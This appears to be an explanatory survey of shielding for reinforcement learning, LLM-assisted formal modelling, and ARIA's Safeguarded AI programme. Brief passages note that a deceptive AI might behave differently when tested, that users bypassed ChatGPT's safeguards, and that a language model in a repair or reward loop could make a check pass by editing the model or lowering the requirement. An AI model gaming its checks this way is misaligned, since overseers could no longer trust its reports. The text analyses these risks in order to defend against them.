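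The program also has to rule out transitions that never appeared in the samples. To make this possible, someone must either list all the possible transitions or state a minimum probability that every real transition must have. Suppose this minimum is 0.01, and the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to 0.992. An unseen outcome could then have a probability of at most 0.008, which is below the minimum, so it can't exist. Unlike methods that simply treat unobserved events as impossible, this one justifies ruling them out, but only if the stated minimum is right. To cover an event that happens once in a million trips, the minimum would have to be one in a million, and the program would need millions of samples of each action.

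In two of the test problems, the shield needed far fewer states than the full problem. In a version of Pacman, the player collects coins while a ghost chases it through 28 free cells. The coins alone have up to 2²⁸ arrangements, or about 268 million, but the shield ignores them and tracks only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states. In a media-streaming problem, leaving out the data buffer, which affects the reward but not safety, reduced 44,440 possible observations to 2,222 states. The third problem was a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, in which the robot sometimes slips.

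With 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state, the robust shields met the required probability of safety in every environment where the program could construct them. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed with small or moderate amounts of data, although their controllers often earned high rewards. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 15% one, so the proof is better evidence for the robust shields than the tests.

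In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave such wide intervals that no robust shield could meet the safety requirement. With somewhat more data, the shielded controllers were safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those obtained with a shield that used exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test an unshielded learner, so their results don't show how much the safety requirement itself reduces reward.

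### Learning about the hazard during operation

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that improves while the system runs. An expert writes a hybrid-system model with unknown quantities and proves that the controller is safe for any values of those quantities within given bounds. Measurements during operation tighten the bounds, which lets the shield allow more actions.

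One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. The train may accelerate only if it could still stop afterwards:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the position, v the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. For a train at 20 metres per second, with A = B = 1 metre per second squared and T = 1 second, this requires 241 metres of free track. If the track might slope downhill, gravity adds to the acceleration and works against the brakes. If the only known bound on this effect is 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield requires 483 metres. If measurements show that the effect is at most 0.1 metres per second squared, the requirement falls to 268 metres.

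The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the shield is designed for an error probability of one in 100 million, a single measurement needs a margin of about 1.1, while the average of 100 measurements needs only 0.11. On a track with a varying slope, older measurements come from further back and need an extra margin for the distance. The controller must learn when to average many measurements and when to rely on a few recent ones.

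Each update uses part of a fixed allowance for such errors. In most of the experiments, the allowance was one in ten million per episode, enough for ten updates at the error rate above. Once the allowance is gone, the bounds stop improving but remain valid. The controller must also choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, because it could otherwise keep only the ones that favour faster driving.

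Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield. The table shows average rewards over three training runs, and the average number of crashes per run for the unshielded learner.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes after training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 | 1.3 |
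| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 | 0 |
| Train, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 | 25 |

No crashes occurred with either kind of shield, during or after training. The adaptive shield reduced reward only slightly, except on the hill, where the controller's reward was about 16% lower than without a shield. The simulated worlds all satisfied the model's assumptions, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software behaves as proved.

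In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge at night with a lamp. The fixed shield has no way to determine where the bridge is, so it can never allow a crossing. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The aircraft task is a variant of ACAS X in which the other aircraft either follows the system's rules or may do anything. Once the controller detects that the other aircraft follows the rules, it can make a gentler manoeuvre.

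The proofs took much less work than those for the full ACAS X table. The four case studies, one of which covers both the irregular and the smoother tracks, produced 32 statements to prove, and 27 of them needed no human help or only a trivial hint. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user of KeYmaera X could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Running the shield added less than 15% to the training time. But the expert still has to write the equations, state the limits on the slope and how quickly it changes, and describe the sensor noise, and position and speed have to be known exactly.

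### What the safety model still has to contain

Ignoring the coins in Pacman is correct only because they don't affect how Pacman or the ghost moves. If the ghost sped up when few coins were left, the model with 4,624 states would be wrong, and the shield would allow moves that lead straight to the ghost. Whoever builds the model has to know which variables matter before leaving the others out. If the warehouse model leaves out the forklifts, a shield built from it will fail to account for them, just as a complete controller would.

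The shield also needs to observe these variables. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations without affecting the score. A real robot has no such access. If it estimates the distance to a person from a camera image, the shield receives any error in that estimate, and the proof doesn't cover such errors.

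A shield that doesn't look far enough ahead can detect a hazard too late to prevent the accident. A car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. If its shield checks only whether the car can avoid an accident for the next five seconds, the car can get to about 113 metres from a cliff before the shield detects a problem, and by then it can't stop in time. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and so does tracking past events. In one version of the bomb grid, a robot that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps, and tracking this multiplies the number of states by 22.

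A shield that keeps a warehouse robot from running out of power in a busy aisle would have to track the battery level, the route to the nearest charger and whether another robot is using that charger. Its model would then have to cover much of the warehouse, and state explosion would return. Shielding saves the most effort when the hazard is local, as in the water tank.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the PRISM model for simple grid worlds, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. This is possible because a grid world is a program whose rules are already written down, but nobody has such a program for a real warehouse.

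A shield can also make the task harder or impossible. Safety specifications only forbid things, so a robot that never leaves the start satisfies every rule about collisions. Suppose the warehouse owner builds a robust shield from the earlier interval table and limits the probability of a collision to 0.07. The short corridor's worst-case risk is 0.06, which is within the limit. The long corridor's is at least 0.080, so the robot may choose it on at most about half of its first attempts. The true collision probability there might be only 0.01, but the robot would need many trips to learn this, and the shield limits those trips. If the owner lowers the limit to 0.05, no shield can guarantee that limit for a robot that has to make the delivery.

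## Using language models to write the formal model

Someone has to write a shield's safety model, even when the model is small. Warehouse workers can describe their workplace in ordinary language, and a language model can turn that description into PRISM code or a temporal-logic formula within minutes. If the results were reliable, language models could do much of the work that now requires a specialist.

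### The loop of drafting, checking and repairing

Language models often make mistakes in formal code, so researchers combine them with a model checker. The language model writes a draft, and the checker reports any errors or a run that violates a requirement. The language model then revises the draft until the checker finds no more problems.

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop around PAT, a model checker for systems whose parts run at the same time. Its models contain no probabilities. The user describes the system and lists properties, stating whether each should be true or false. One example is a car with a driver, a key, a door and a motor. The system must never get stuck, the key must never be locked inside, and the car must never drive without a driver.

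1. One language model extracts the constants, variables and actions from the description. For each action, it states the conditions under which the action is possible and what the action changes.
2. The same model writes a detailed plan in English that corresponds to the code line by line.
3. Another language model translates the plan into PAT's language. Its prompt includes a short guide to the syntax and the most similar example from a small collection.
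4. PAT checks every property. If a result differs from what the user expected, PAT returns a sequence of events that shows why.
5. The program turns this sequence into a repair instruction. It suspects actions that occur late or often in the sequence. If something bad can happen, it suggests stricter conditions for these actions, and if something good never happens, looser ones. The loop then returns to step 4, up to five times.

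The description of the car includes only two actions, starting and stopping driving. The language model adds from general knowledge that driving requires a running engine and some fuel. In one draft it left out the need for a driver, and PAT found a run in which the owner gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and the car then drives off. Since "start driving" was the last action in this run, the program suggested requiring the owner to be in the car for that action.

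### How well PAT-Agent works

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on 40 systems with 133 properties in total. Most of the systems came from PAT's library, and the rest came from a textbook and a set of exercises for another modelling language. They used o3-mini for planning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the code, both from early 2025. For comparison, they had single language models write the code with the same syntax guide and examples but without a plan or repairs.

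| Method | Models that compile | Models with the expected result for every property |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 75% | 47.5% |
| o3-mini alone | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| PAT-Agent without planning | 75% | 60% |
| PAT-Agent without repairs | 100% | 75% |
| PAT-Agent | 100% | 100% |

Planning seems to matter most for getting code that compiles. Repairs then raised the number of fully successful systems from 30 to 35 after two rounds and to 40 after five. The median time per system was 4.3 minutes.

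The perfect score needs careful interpretation because the repair loop stops when every property has the expected result, which is also how the researchers measured success. A stricter test would have used properties that played no part in the repairs. Each system also had only about three properties, so many wrong models could pass. For example, the three requirements for the car all hold in a model where the owner walks up to the car and away again forever. In that model, nothing gets stuck, the key never gets inside, and the car never moves.

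A user study gives somewhat better evidence. Twenty people with a background in computer science, most of whom had never used PAT, modelled four systems. Half used PAT-Agent, and the others could use anything else, including language models. The PAT-Agent group wrote 99.6% of the properties correctly, compared with 75% for the other group. Their finished models gave the right result for 96.9% of a set of reference properties, compared with 66.3%. They also took about 13 minutes instead of 17. So the tool seems to help beginners turn a description into a formal model. But Zuo and colleagues gave all the participants clear descriptions, so the study didn't test whether beginners can describe a real system correctly.

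### Parsing, satisfying the properties and describing reality

There are three different tests that a generated model can pass or fail. The checker must be able to read it, it must satisfy the stated properties, and it must describe the real system. Suppose the warehouse owner tells a language model that, at shift change, about one trip in ten through the short corridor ends in a collision. The language model writes

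```
[short] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.15:(s'=2);
```

PRISM rejects this line because the probabilities add up to 1.05. The language model corrects 0.15 to 0.10, and the model now parses. PRISM then computes a success probability of 0.90, which is below the required 0.93. The language model revises the line again:

```
[short] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2);
```

This version parses and satisfies the requirement, so the loop ends. But the second repair removed the hazard only from the model, and the robot still crashes on one trip in ten at shift change. PRISM can't detect the error because it checks only the model and accepts either 0.05 or 0.10 as a valid probability.

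The repair to the car model has the same problem, though it is less obvious. If engineers are still designing the car, the added condition is a useful design decision, which they can implement with a sensor that prevents the car from driving without somebody in the seat. If the model is meant to describe an existing car without such a sensor, the condition is false. The code is the same in both cases. A repair loop should therefore change only the parts of the model that the designer controls. For the warehouse, it could change the rule for when the robot enters the corridor, but not the behaviour of the forklifts.

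Users can also keep a hazard in the model by listing it as something that must be possible. PAT-Agent already allows this, because each property comes with an expected result. If the user states that a forklift must be able to enter the corridor, any repair that makes this impossible fails the check. The York engineers checked their model of the work cell for the same reason. This method only works for hazards that somebody has thought of.

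Language models may be able to help with the others. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by Wu and Lee in which GPT-4 proposed properties for existing models. Wu and Lee recommend that developers write their own list first and then use the language model to look for what they missed. If somebody described a warehouse but left out forklifts, a language model might well mention them. That would raise a good question for the owner, though it wouldn't show that the final list was complete.

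### Translating the requirements

Translation can also introduce errors into the specification. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small language models that run on a company's own computers to translate English requirements into LTL. It blocks any output that would break LTL's grammar and adds translations of similar requirements to the prompt as examples.

On 36 difficult sentences, their best setup produced a valid formula at least 97% of the time, and the formula had the meaning an expert intended in 75% of cases. When the researchers removed examples that closely matched the test sentences, the 75% fell to 50%, or to 64% if other plausible readings also counted as correct.

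Some of these sentences really are ambiguous. One has the same form as "whenever the light barrier and the range finder are not working, the robot eventually stops". This could mean that the robot stops if either sensor fails:

G ( ¬(barrier ∧ finder) → F stop )

It could also mean that the robot stops only if both fail:

G ( (¬barrier ∧ ¬finder) → F stop )

The system chose the expert's reading of the original sentence, "either", when its collection contained a near-copy with that translation. Otherwise it chose "both". A robot built to the "both" formula may keep working with one broken sensor, and a model checker would confirm that it meets its specification.

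A consistency check can catch some errors of this kind. Andresel and colleagues entered three deliberately conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The language model mistranslated the second as "no request is ever made". The checker reported a contradiction between this formula and the third requirement, which pointed to the mistake. Without the third requirement, the faulty formulas would have passed, because a system with no requests satisfies the other two.

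Fixed translation rules avoid some of this uncertainty. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in restricted English. The tool recognises 560 combinations of conditions and timing, and translates each into a temporal-logic formula that PRISM can read. The same sentence always gives the same formula. To test the rules, the researchers generated random models and compared PRISM's results with the intended meaning of each combination. They then used the language on 334 requirements from research and industry.

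Mavridou and colleagues had to decide, for instance, which part of a sentence a probability applies to. Suppose a robot must stop with probability at least 0.9 if a person enters the corridor, and people enter on 5% of trips. If the 0.9 applied to the whole sentence, a robot that never stops would satisfy the requirement, because on 95% of trips there is nobody to stop for. They therefore apply the probability to the robot's response. An engineer writing formulas by hand or a language model could easily apply it to the whole sentence by mistake.

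### Findings across 34 studies

Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 34 peer-reviewed articles published between 2022 and April 2026. Sixteen reported strong or promising results, five reported weak ones, and the rest were in between. The most consistent pattern was that language models are fairly good at syntax but often miss the intended meaning. Several studies mainly checked whether the output parsed or compiled and hardly tested its meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that a formal model that parses but is wrong can give developers false confidence.

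Most of the studies used small, hand-picked examples, and many researchers judged the results by reading them. The same prompt can produce a correct formal model on one attempt and a faulty one on the next, and few articles address this.

Only one of the 34 studies generated Markov decision processes (MDPs). Saccon and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini to turn descriptions of robot tasks into MDPs. Storm then computed the best controller, a table of states and actions that the robot could use. They found that the method worked in several domains. This is close to what the warehouse owner would need, but one study is very little evidence. If a description gives no probabilities, a language model has to guess them, just as an expert would, unless somebody estimates them from data. Zuo and colleagues list probabilistic and hybrid models as future work for PAT-Agent.

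These studies probably underestimate current language models. Most used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and none used a model newer than GPT-5. In one experiment, GPT-4 never produced a formal model that compiled on the first attempt. In another, GPT-5 did well at writing formal models in the correct syntax, while GPT-4o did much worse. Newcomb and Ochoa call for repeating the older experiments with current systems. Better language models should make fewer coding errors and may interpret a description more accurately, but they still can't check whether the description is true from its text alone.

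### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to use these methods for far more than warehouses. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave differently when it detects a test. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

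Their proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that probability, provided it becomes reliable with enough computation. The AI system can remain a black box, like a learned controller behind a shield.

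This has the same basic structure as the warehouse example but a wider scope, because the world model has to include every future effect that matters for the specification. If the specification forbids harm to people and the AI system gives medical advice, the model has to describe a good deal of medicine and human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

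| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal models, tested for whether it gives enough weight to models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
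| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

They expect people can write the model by hand where the environment is well understood, as engineers have done for aircraft controllers. For more complex systems, they suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which describe random processes in readable code. This could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly level 4, depending on how thoroughly someone checks the result. They name predictive accuracy as a main difficulty.

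Another suggestion is to learn many possible models from data and give each a probability, so that the verifier can account for disagreement between them. The most ambitious suggestion is to derive models from physics and prove that each simplification is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect physical model wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from the laws of physics.

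### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They first argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but ε must be very small. For a system that makes one decision per second, a guarantee of 0.99 for one year needs an ε of about three in ten billion. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years without an error.

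Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a good argument against the claim that the world is unpredictable, but a weaker one for verification, which needs a model that people can check and a computer can analyse. An AI system's ability to predict may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. A safety proof also has to cover everything the system might do, whereas a plan only has to work in the situations that arise.

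The third reply builds on the usual defence of formal models, that every approach relies on assumptions and a model makes them explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety any other way. That may be true, but then strong guarantees could be impossible for such systems, and developers would have to rely on weaker evidence or not build them.

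Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. They propose instead to specify a set of behaviours and require a proof that covers all of them, as if people were opponents in a game. This works if the set is small enough. But if the set includes every possible action, a warehouse worker can jump in front of a moving robot, and no robot that moves among people can be proved safe.

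The specification may be just as hard to write. A self-driving car's specification can consist of traffic rules and limits on collisions. But for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, somebody has to define harm, and people disagree about what counts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using simpler substitutes in many cases, or several specifications at once.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

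ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing and checking formal models, specialised AI systems that could use these tools, and applications in physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. The programme was meant to show that such AI systems can be useful and come with guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

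In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting teams for the second phase of the work on specialised AI systems. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. ARIA now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon anyway, so paying a separate team to develop them seemed much less valuable. The agency moved £18 million from this work to the tools.

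ARIA then made cybersecurity the programme's main application. In 2026 it announced on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would not go ahead with the planned second phase on cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical equipment. It again gave faster AI progress as the reason. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make the riskiest AI systems openly available, which ARIA now considers refuted. Projects from the first phase continue to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of them.

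A new programme thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, and in *Safeguarded AI* she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having many AI agents write software and models, along with proofs that they are correct. Ammann still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible uses. The programme ends in late 2027.

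ARIA cancelled the second phase before any team could try verified controllers for physical systems, so the programme has not yet shown whether they work on the scale first planned. Its stated reasons for cancelling concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for moving to cybersecurity, but the move also avoids part of the modelling problem. A program's code already defines what the program does, whereas somebody has to work out how a warehouse behaves. Somebody still has to specify what either system should do.

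Describing a system can take a lot of work. In one of the first-phase projects, a team led by the start-up HASH is studying how AI could make medicine supply chains more reliable. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 industry professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising applications. It is now working with companies to build and test them. A language model could have written the code for such models quickly, but much of what the team needed to know was probably not written down and had to come from those professionals.

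Ammann expects people's work to shift toward examining specifications and assumptions, because mistakes can remain mainly there if AI agents write the proofs and a small trusted program checks them. Part of the programme develops ways to help people with this, such as showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. The programme also plans to check during operation whether new observations still fit the model.

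### Writing and checking models during operation

In all these methods, the model is finished before the system starts work. Delgrange proposes that an agent should also write new models when it meets something unfamiliar. Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse finds its usual corridor blocked. A language model proposes a specification for the new situation or divides the task into smaller ones. It then uses the robot's observations to write a PRISM program that describes how this part of the warehouse might work. A verifier such as Storm checks the program and reports any problems for the language model to fix. The robot computes a controller from the program, tries it on one small task, and uses what it observes to improve the PRISM model in the next round.

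This loop has an advantage over the one in PAT-Agent because each round ends with an observation of the real world. If a side aisle is always free in the generated model and the robot meets a forklift there, the next version can include forklifts. But the robot learns this by driving into the aisle, so it needs a shield or a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the new model. A few trips also provide little evidence about rare accidents.

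Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, without experiments. He warns that the generated programs may contradict themselves, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that small errors in the formal model or the specification may grow from round to round. He also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model, which could teach it to write better formal code. However, if the reward depends only on whether the specification holds, the language model gets the same reward for changing 0.10 to 0.05 as for finding a safer route. The reward would also have to depend on how well the formal model predicts what the robot then observes.

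The language model in this proposal may revise the specification as well as the formal model. This makes sense when the old specification mentions a corridor that is now blocked. But the language model could also lower the required success probability from 0.93 to 0.90, and the short corridor would then pass even at shift change. To prevent this, the owner could fix the safety requirements in advance and let the language model change only the route and the order of the tasks.
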